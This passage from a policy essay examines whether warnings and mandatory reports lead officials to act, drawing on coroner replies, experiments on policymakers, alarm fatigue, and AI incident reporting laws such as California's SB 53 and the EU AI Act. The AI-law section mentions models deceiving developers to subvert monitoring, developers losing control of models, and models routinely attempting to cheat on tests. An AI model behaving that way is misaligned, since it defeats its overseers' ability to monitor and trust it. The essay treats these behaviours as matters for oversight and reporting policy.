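WHO did not have to explain to MSF why it was waiting. If it had been required to answer in public, Chan's staff could hardly have written that declaring an emergency might offend Guinea. A duty to reply should matter most when officials would be embarrassed to give their real reasons. But they may give a more respectable reason instead, and the mental health replies suggest that many organisations are good at this.

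The most useful evidence on what organisations do after a compulsory reply comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where coroners may recommend specific remedies. Since November 2009, public bodies there have had to reply within three months, and the court publishes their replies. Because written replies can be vague, Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014) surveyed the recipients for *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?* Ninety of 153 organisations took part, having received 164 recommendations between them.

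The organisations said they had carried out 60 of these recommendations (37%) in response to the coroner and rejected 45 (27%). In the other 59 cases (36%), they had already taken the recommended action for another reason, often an internal investigation. The recommendations came nearly three years after the death on average, so organisations had time to act first. They said they had adopted 57% of the recommendations that asked for something new. This figure may be too high, since they were reporting on themselves.

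An earlier survey, from before the duty existed, found that organisations in Victoria had accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part. The two surveys show no clear effect of the duty on adoption, but they are hard to compare. They counted differently, and the earlier researchers could not classify the response to another 34% of recommendations, so the true figure may have been higher.

The recipients thought the duty to reply had some influence. For 31 of the 60 adopted recommendations, they said knowing their reply was compulsory and public had been an important reason to act. They cited damage to their reputation for 37 and preventing injury or death for 56, though an organisation would naturally prefer to stress the last reason.

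There is stronger evidence that naming recipients who fail to reply leads to replies than that replies lead to action. Replies also record refusals and the reasons for them. In Victoria, recipients rejected 18 recommendations as impractical and 11 as too expensive, and some of these may have been bad ideas. Sutherland and colleagues did not set out to evaluate the duty to reply, and only half of the organisations expected the recommendations they had received to prevent deaths or injuries. Other Australian states required replies only for certain deaths, such as those in custody, or not at all. Researchers could therefore compare how adoption of recommendations changed in Victoria and in those states after 2009, and whether similar deaths became rarer.

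## Experiments on officials, and studies of warning fatigue

The organisations in Victoria could say why they had followed a coroner's advice, but nobody could observe what they would have done without it. Experiments that randomly choose which officials to inform can estimate this, and economists and political scientists have run several. Most of these experiments gave officials research about public programmes rather than warnings of danger, so any lesson for emergencies is indirect.

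### Mayors and a cheap policy

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a confederation of Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are good subjects for an experiment on policymaking because they can adopt many local policies on their own authority. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment, and the mayors took home a printed summary.

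About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised the use of reminders by only about 4 points. This smaller figure may be the better guide to the effect of warning a government, because the sender of a warning can usually only invite officials to read it.

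Mayors who could not run again were about as likely as the others to attend and to adopt the letters. If votes had been the main motive, they should have been less likely to do either. But only about 16% of the mayors were in their second and last term, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

A reminder letter is one of the easiest things a researcher could ask a mayor to adopt, because it is cheap, brings in money and offends few people. Sending letters unnecessarily wastes some postage, a much smaller risk than evacuating a town for nothing, which may lose a mayor the next election. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that some mayors may have adopted the letters simply because they learned they existed or because someone recommended them, regardless of the evidence.

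The same researchers ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipalities, and could then learn the result of a real study. On average, officials who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

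Officials gave larger studies more weight, but the difference was too small. One study was about 11 times as large as another, so under simple assumptions it should get 11 times as much weight under Bayes' rule, relative to the official's earlier belief. Officials gave it 1.8 times as much. The experiment doesn't show whether they trusted the large study too little or the small one too much. If officials treat corroboration the same way, ten independent reports might count for only about twice as much as one.

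Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar insensitivity. They surveyed 400 people at or through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, about a fifth of them policymakers and the rest researchers or aid agency staff. Respondents estimated the likelihood of various effects of a hypothetical school programme. They then saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with either a narrow or a wide confidence interval (the range within which the true effect probably lies).

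Respondents should have revised their beliefs more when the interval was narrow, but they paid too little attention to its width. They also ended up overconfident, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than Bayes' rule would justify. Policymakers started out more certain than researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

Respondents also revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad. An incident report is bad news, so officials with this bias would underreact to it. I would not rely on that prediction, because Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among the Brazilian officials, and disappointing results from a school programme are very different from a report that people are in danger. Respondents took better account of precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. An analyst might similarly do better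 to tell a busy director that 12 hospitals have reported the fault than to quote a statistical score.

### Cities that had tested the policy themselves

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) looked at officials who had evidence from their own trials, unlike the mayors in Brazil, who heard about trials in other places. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials of letters and emails to residents. One trial tested whether a simpler letter persuaded more people to pay overdue traffic fines. The changes were cheap, and the departments had approved them before the trials began. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked each department whether it had used any of the tested versions since.

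Cities adopted the changes tested in only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant benefit, and 25% of those that had produced an uncertain benefit or none. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third. That difference was not statistically significant, but 73 trials are too few to rule out a real influence.

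A much better predictor was whether the city had already been sending the letter. When a trial had revised an existing letter or email, the city adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When the trial had required a new one, it did so in six of 52 (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. Somebody only has to change the wording of a letter that already goes out every month, but a new letter stops unless somebody decides to continue it. The gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage does not explain it. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so the general competence of the city does not explain it either.

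The researchers also asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes. The employees put a high value on getting decision-makers to prioritize the change, and ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

Cities were not randomly assigned to have an existing letter, and they may have lacked one on subjects their leaders cared little about. Still, the finding suggests that a report is more likely to lead to action if officials already have a procedure it can trigger. The scientists at Pinatubo created such a procedure a month before the eruption, when they agreed alert levels with civil defence officials. An agency that receives a report of a new kind of harm usually has to invent its response, so it is more like the cities that would have had to start a new letter.

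### More evidence for people who disagree with it

Officials often have views that a report contradicts. Martin Baekgaard, a Danish political scientist, and his colleagues tested how such views affect the way officials read simple figures. In 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Some councillors saw how many parents were satisfied or dissatisfied with each of two schools, and had to say which school did better. The question had a correct answer, but finding it took some arithmetic. The satisfaction rates were 84% and 75%.

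When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. The researchers told other councillors that one school was public and the other private, a contested subject in Danish politics. In that experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, councillors answered correctly 84% to 98% of the time when the figures strongly supported their views, and 38% to 61% of the time when the figures most contradicted them.

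A third experiment varied the amount of evidence. Councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre using success rates for one, three or five kinds of injury, and the same centre was better for every injury shown. The researchers had expected more figures to make the right answer harder to resist. Instead, when the private centre was better, the gap in accuracy between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one figure to 50 with five, mostly because supporters became more accurate. Opponents' accuracy changed little. When the public centre was better, the gap also grew, but the increase could have been due to chance.

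This suggests that more evidence did not help the councillors who most needed it. The stronger claim, that it made them do worse, has little support. We can also learn little from the experiment about independent corroboration, because all five figures came from one source in one table. The councillors had nothing to lose by answering wrongly about an invented clinic, whereas an official who misreads a real warning may have to explain the mistake to an inquiry.

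The Brazilian officials had shown no tendency to favour evidence that fitted their beliefs. The subject may explain the difference, since politicians are more likely to hold a firm position on private schools than on the exact effect of a nursery programme. If so, officials should judge a report of a faulty pump more fairly than a report that a minister's favourite policy is causing harm.

The most direct experiment would send real officials a warning backed by one, two or five independent sources and record what they do. Nobody seems to have run it, and inventing a warning would be hard to defend ethically. An agency could run a similar experiment with genuine reports by randomly choosing which cover notes include the number of independent sources that agree, as long as every reader can still see the full file.

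### Why most alarms are false

The officials in these experiments saw a few pieces of evidence on one occasion. Staff at a regulator may read reports all year, and most may be false alarms even if whoever selects them does it well.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 events are real threats. A screen, which could be a computer program or a team of analysts, catches nine of the ten (90%) and wrongly flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless events (5%). Only nine of its about 509 alarms, or less than 2%, are real. Harmless events are so much more common than threats that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

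An official who investigates 50 of these alarms has about a 41% chance of finding no threats, even though the screen is working as designed, and she might reasonably conclude that the screen is useless. Yet a threat is about 18 times as likely after an alarm as before it, and acting on an alarm is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.8% of the harm it would prevent if the threat is real.

| Screen (invented figures) | Real threats caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
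|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| The same screen with a stricter threshold | 6 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Two independent screens that must both raise an alarm | 8 | 25 | 24% |

The stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but also misses three more real threats. Adding a second screen of the same quality works much better, if its mistakes are independent of the first screen's.

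### Crying wolf

Many officials fear that false alarms will lead people to ignore real ones. Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, studied this in the laboratory and described the work in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and later announced another. The volunteers showed fewer signs of fear the second time, for example in their heart rate. Israel's false alarm in the spring of 1973 may have had the same effect. But Breznitz mainly measured fear, and people who are less afraid may still act on a warning.

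Tornado warnings provide evidence on real behaviour, because about three-quarters of American warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

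LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found a much weaker effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Their participants had a task close to a public official's, deciding over many simulated nights whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt was a false alarm. A modest reduction in false alarms did not make people significantly more likely to follow the advice, although decisions were worse when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

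Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have taken action, perhaps because people who take shelter at every warning are more likely to notice when nothing happens.

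Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while Lim and colleagues asked people to recall what they had done, which left out anyone a tornado had killed. There were also few south-eastern counties with a good record to compare. Their average false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false. If people stop paying attention once half of all warnings are false, comparing counties at 80% and 100% would not show it.

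The casualty figures have a different weakness. Areas with many false alarms may also have more mobile homes or worse radar coverage, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences it includes. An earlier survey of 804 residents, by Trainor and colleagues, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act on warnings, but that they too had no accurate idea of the local false-alarm ratio. A ratio that people misjudge seems unlikely to make them complacent, unless they react to their own experiences without keeping count. Other differences between counties might also explain why people in some were less likely to act.

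The burden of obeying a warning also matters. Sheltering from a tornado takes little time, so it can be sensible even if most warnings are false. Closing a port or recalling a drug is far more expensive, so I expect false alarms to affect officials more than householders, though the surveys of householders can't show whether that's true.

Forecasters had made this trade-off by 2017, when they were using a higher threshold for warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The higher threshold made them more likely to miss storms and left residents less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and late warnings affected casualties about equally, so a stricter threshold would not clearly save lives.

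### Nurses and financial investigators

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

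Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital to find out whether alarms that need no action slow their responses to later alarms. In the first study, published in 2015, nurses took longer to respond if they had been exposed to more of these alarms in the previous two hours. A larger study in 2017, covering more than 11,000 alarms, found no such relationship. Fewer than 1% of those alarms required action, and nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond. But they responded in about a minute when the monitor signalled a potentially fatal heart rhythm, and in about half the usual time if an earlier alarm for the same patient had been real.

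The nurses in the larger study responded fastest to the alarms that were most serious or most likely to be real, so they were evidently not ignoring alarms indiscriminately. Workload also mattered. Nurses with one patient took three and a half minutes to respond, compared with more than ten for those with two or more. Nurses also became slower as their shift went on.

Financial investigators also receive a great many reports, but for a different reason. American banks file them to avoid fines, which is why Takáts predicted that they would report too much. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Their systems produced about 16 million alerts in 2017, from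 which staff filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up 4% of the reports. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) put the figure at about 10% for similar reports in the European Union, unchanged since 2006.

Banks would like to file fewer reports, so they have an interest in showing that investigators don't use them. The 4% also counts only cases in which investigators followed up with the bank. An investigator can search FinCEN's database for a suspect's name and find a three-year-old report without the bank knowing. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72% had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those reports include routine reports of large cash transactions. The 72% is a share of staff, not of reports, so most reports could still go unused.

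High volume is less of a problem for a searchable archive than for an alarm system. A nurse has to decide about each alarm as it sounds, while an unread bank report can become useful later, when a second piece of evidence leads someone to look for it. This only helps with investigating the past, because a report of a danger that will cause harm next week is of little use if someone finds it in three years.

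### Lost trust, lack of time and justified doubt

People use the word "fatigue" for at least three problems. An official may have come to trust a source less than it deserves, she may believe the source but have no time to read what it sends, or she may be ignoring a source that is in fact poor. In all three cases, an outsider sees only an unanswered report, but a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

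A researcher can tell whether an official has lost trust in a source by comparing her beliefs about its accuracy with its record. In the example of the screen, 1.8% of alarms are real. An official who thinks about 2% are real understands the source well, even if she rejects nearly everything it sends. One who thinks 0.1% are real trusts it too little. She needs to see its full record, including the threats it caught, and an explanation of why it produces so many false alarms. Attaching a probability to each warning, as LeClerc and Joslyn did, also helps, because a warning of a 10% chance isn't proved false when nothing happens. Ugarov (2023) estimates that tornado warnings with probabilities would reduce deaths. People would probably spend more time sheltering in total, but they would do it when it mattered more, so the overall cost of their lost time would fall.

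By contrast, an official who lacks time is slow with good and bad reports alike, and speeds up when her workload falls, as the nurses with one patient did. Publishing the source's record won't help her, because she already believes the source, and asking senders for longer, more persuasive reports would give her more to read. She needs more colleagues, software that merges duplicates, or a rule that puts the most serious reports first. NHTSA cut duplicates when it stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash if they had nothing new to add.

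When a source is unreliable, the official is right to discount it, and training her to take every alarm seriously would only waste her time. The source has to improve, or someone has to check its reports before they reach her. In an intensive care unit, a short wait can filter out many useless alarms. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) calculated that a 19-second delay before an alarm sounded would have eliminated about two-thirds of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to nothing, because many problems corrected themselves. An agency could similarly telephone the hospital before passing a report upwards. Charging a fee for each report, as Takáts proposed for banks, might discourage careless senders, but it would also discourage a nurse who has nothing to gain by reporting.

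An agency could test whether its staff are overloaded or have lost trust in a sender by planting reports at both busy and quiet times, some describing real past dangers and others harmless events. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If staff miss the reports of real dangers only in busy weeks, the agency needs more staff or better sorting. If they also miss these reports in quiet weeks, but catch them when the sender's name is removed, they have probably lost trust in the sender.

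## AI incident reporting laws: who must report, and what the receiver may do

Staff at the offices that receive AI incident reports have had little time to become overloaded or to lose trust in the companies that report to them. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until 2 August. A more basic problem in California is that the law lets officials do little with a report except read it and pass it on.

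### Who must report what, and to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to frontier developers. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), that means anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Few companies can afford that much computing. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

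New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three laws define a reportable event in the same words.

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (Article 55) and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73). The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

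| Regime and start date | Who reports | What event | How fast, and to whom | What the receiver may then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Review the report, pass it to other parts of government and publish a yearly summary; the attorney general can seek fines for failing to report |
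| New York, RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Make detailed rules and publish a yearly summary; the attorney general can seek fines |
| EU, Article 55 (duty since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay", to the Commission's AI Office | Demand information, test the model, require changes or withdrawal, and impose fines |
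| EU, Article 73 (December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incidents" | 2 to 15 days, to a national authority | Order a withdrawal or recall; the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days |
| China (August 2023 and November 2025) | AI service providers and network operators | Illegal output; the more serious cybersecurity incidents | Usually four hours for cybersecurity incidents, to the internet regulator | Inspect, order corrections and suspend the service |
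| US federal government | No legal duty | None defined in law | The White House wants immediate disclosure | No powers specific to AI incidents |
| United Kingdom | No legal duty | None defined in law | Voluntary | Test models by agreement with companies |

Chinese officials designed their rules to address illegal content and network security. If an AI system broke into another company's computers, the operator would probably have to report a cybersecurity incident, but a developer whose model deceived it without causing a breach probably would not have to report the deception.

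In September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). In October, a new White House task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

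The American state laws also leave out most of the people who use AI. A company that downloads a freely available model and runs it as an agent that acts on a computer by itself has no duty to report what the agent does. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that independent incident reporting is urgently needed for such agents. They cite University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models could power a self-spreading malicious program. Frontier developers might never learn of an incident of that kind, and so would not report it.

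### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
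4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only incidents with certain causes, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

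The first category is narrow. If a foreign government copied the weights of an American company's best model, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then the thief might have used the model for months, and investigators might struggle to link the injury to the theft. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill added the condition of death or bodily injury.

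Only the fourth category covers an event that has harmed nobody, and it sets three conditions. A company's lawyer has to decide whether the model's behaviour was deceptive, whether the test was designed to provoke it, and whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose the lawyer thinks each condition is 60% likely to be met and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are met is then about 22% (0.6³), so the lawyer can honestly advise the company that it probably has no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena doubted on similar grounds that the state laws covered the most prominent AI intrusion of July 2026.

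### What the Office of Emergency Services can do with a report

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the limit is 24 hours, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. The developer makes that urgent disclosure to an appropriate authority, such as the police, so the state's Office of Emergency Services might not be the first to hear of the most dangerous incidents.

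The reporting form needs to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena say an official would next want to know how hard it was for the model to get past its restrictions, whether anything similar had happened before, how long the company took to notice, and whether any of the harm is continuing. A developer that learns the answers later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

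The Office must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. The Office or the attorney general may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, after strongly considering trade secrets, public safety and security. Starting in 2027, the Office must also publish an annual summary that does not identify any company.

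The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no such penalty. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. If that company saw a one-in-four chance of the state discovering a hidden incident, its expected fine would be at most $250,000, which might be much less than it would lose by delaying a product. The fear of being caught giving a false account may be a stronger deterrent, as it should have been for Cruise.

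In its findings, included in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature hopes that reports will help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Yet the reporting section gives the Office no power to respond. On the scale of official action, the Office can ask a question (level 1), but the company may decline to answer. It cannot inspect the model, interview staff or demand records (level 2). It may alert other parts of government (level 3), but the section does not provide for warning other companies that might be at risk. It cannot order a developer to pause or withdraw a model (level 4). It has no general authority to change the definition of an incident, so a change of rule (level 5) usually needs the legislature.

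The attorney general can make up for some of this by investigating and suing under other laws, but a lawsuit is a slow way to stop a system that is causing harm. The state also has few ways to check whether companies report everything they should. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

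Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. This protects trade secrets, but it also stops journalists and voters from finding out if officials ignore a report. The "fire alarm" oversight McCubbins and Schwartz describe works only if people outside the agency can complain about its failures. The annual summary might show that the Office reviewed nine reports, but it wouldn't have to include what anyone did about them.

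California could stop receiving some reports. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard then satisfies the state's reporting duty, even if that standard doesn't require it to send anything to the state. This would spare companies from reporting twice, but California would know less than before unless federal officials shared what they received.

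### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition also depends on harm, but the harm can be much smaller than California's $1 billion figure.

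The Act sets no fixed deadline for reports under Article 55, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show how they comply, does. Signatories must report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code lists copying a model's weights among the serious breaches, so the theft that need not be reported in California should be reported to the Commission within five days. They must also explain the chain of events and the probable cause, update the report at least every four weeks, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta has refused.

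The code cannot remove every doubt about the EU AI Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the most prominent intrusion of 2026 was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. It is also less clear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally and has never sold.

The Commission has far more power than California once it has a report. Under Article 91 it can require a company to hand over documents and information. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows it to test the model or appoint experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation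 in the EU* (2026)). For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The AI Office first used its power to request information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and training data. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until a company proves it complies might hurt more than a fine.

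The Commission doesn't have to use these powers, and the Act sets no deadline for deciding whether to. Article 73 sets a seven-day limit for national authorities, one of the few deadlines in these laws that bind the receiver of a report, but that limit does not apply to the general-purpose models behind the incidents of 2026.

The EU also doesn't require an independent investigation, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. The Commission could investigate incidents itself, but it would need enough staff who understand the models. It had recently added 38 staff to the AI Office when enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They have to oversee companies of every size, so the legal power to test a model may often go unused, as the SEC examiners' power to check Bernard Madoff's trades did.

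### How low the threshold should be

One argument for a narrow threshold is that reporting takes engineers' time while they are trying to contain an incident, and a duty with vague limits takes lawyers' time too. Companies also worry that a report could expose trade secrets or an unrepaired weakness. Finally, officials who receive too many reports may miss the important ones, as in Takáts's model of banks that report every transaction.

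Overload is the most serious of these concerns, but its size depends on how closely officials read each report. Suppose 15 developers each filed two reports a week, for a total of 1,560 a year. Two full-time analysts could handle them if each report took two hours, the time NHTSA allows for its more demanding crash reports. If each took two working days, the office would need about 15 analysts. A state could afford either number, but it might struggle to hire 15 qualified analysts when AI companies can pay them more.

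The number of reports could be much higher if the law covered every attempt by a model to get round a restriction. Arnold and Llerena note that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A developer running millions of tests could produce thousands of such reports a week. A law that covers near misses therefore has to specify which ones companies must report, or let them report totals.

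The main objection to a narrow threshold is that officials will learn only of harm that is already public. If an AI system killed 50 people, the governor would hear about it from the news. Companies' reports are most useful when nobody outside the company can see what happened, which is more likely when a developer tests a model in its own data centre than when a robotaxi drives on a public street. Arnold and Llerena expect companies to be the first to use their own best models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

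They also object that the threshold depends on facts the company may not know yet. Engineers often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether its behaviour is a sign of wider danger, until they have investigated. A company that has to settle those questions before it reports may have good reason to delay, but it could also use them as an excuse to keep quiet.

Arnold and Llerena therefore propose requiring companies to report many kinds of events briefly and a smaller number in detail. Companies would report surprising behaviour by AI systems, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. During an emergency, a company might send only a brief notice and give the details once the problem was under control. Asking for less detail would answer the objection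 about burden better than a high reporting threshold does, because most of the effort goes into the details.

They also want minimum standards for companies' tests. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessment finds, it has a reason to assess less carefully.

Confidentiality is a weaker argument for a narrow threshold, because legislators can keep reports confidential without requiring fewer of them. California already keeps these reports out of public records. But hiding a company's identity is harder than hiding an airline pilot's. There are many thousands of pilots, while so few companies train frontier models that an expert could often guess which one wrote an anonymous report.

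### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that a company has decided not to report. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they disclose dangers connected with catastrophic risk, and allows them to sue. The protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department has less protection. Covered employees may warn of a serious danger before any incident has occurred, so California officials can learn of a risk that the employer has no duty to report.

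When enforcement began, the EU opened a secure inbox where insiders can submit reports, follow their progress and answer officials' questions, all anonymously. The inbox therefore avoids one drawback of NASA's scheme for pilots. A company that builds a product on another company's model can also complain to the Commission about the model's provider. Members of the public have a separate form, but they have to identify themselves and can't use it for complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.

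Whistleblowers are an uncertain substitute for inspection. So few people may know the details of a serious failure that their employer can work out who reported it, even if the report was anonymous. Speaking up may also change nothing, as when Morton Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger.

### Proposals that would join reports to powers

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Companies would have to set out a "national security case" for a frontier system before releasing it, and would have 24 hours to notify an agency of an incident. The agency would then gather information from the company and help to change its safety and security procedures. A report could therefore lead to an investigation and then to binding changes,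 neither of which SB 53 provides for.

One weakness of the plan is that it applies only once a company releases a system. Several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were testing models, some of them unreleased, so the agency would need authority over internal use too. It would also need the power to say no, because otherwise a company whose cooperation is essential can bargain over every change.

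Wei and Heim's study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries suggests that one receiver may not be enough. A government could have both a regulator for serious incidents and a confidential scheme for near misses, as American aviation does, as long as the confidential body can alert the regulator to a pattern and the regulator has to respond. The comparison is limited because aviation has many airlines that share an interest in avoiding crashes, while AI has a few companies competing to be first.

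Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that officials may entrench bad policies if they act early, but that people may come to harm if officials wait for better evidence. Their answer, which goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is to let companies design their own precautions, require them to disclose what they find, and give public bodies the means to check. On this view, SB 53 is mainly a way to collect evidence for later laws, so the lack of emergency powers is less of a fault.

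A law meant to collect evidence should collect plenty of it, and SB 53's categories are too narrow for that. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also count how incident reports are sorted among the choices that will shape the law's effects for years. Two of the contributors have since taken jobs with organizations involved in the reporting. Michael Chen works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar works at Anthropic, which must file them.

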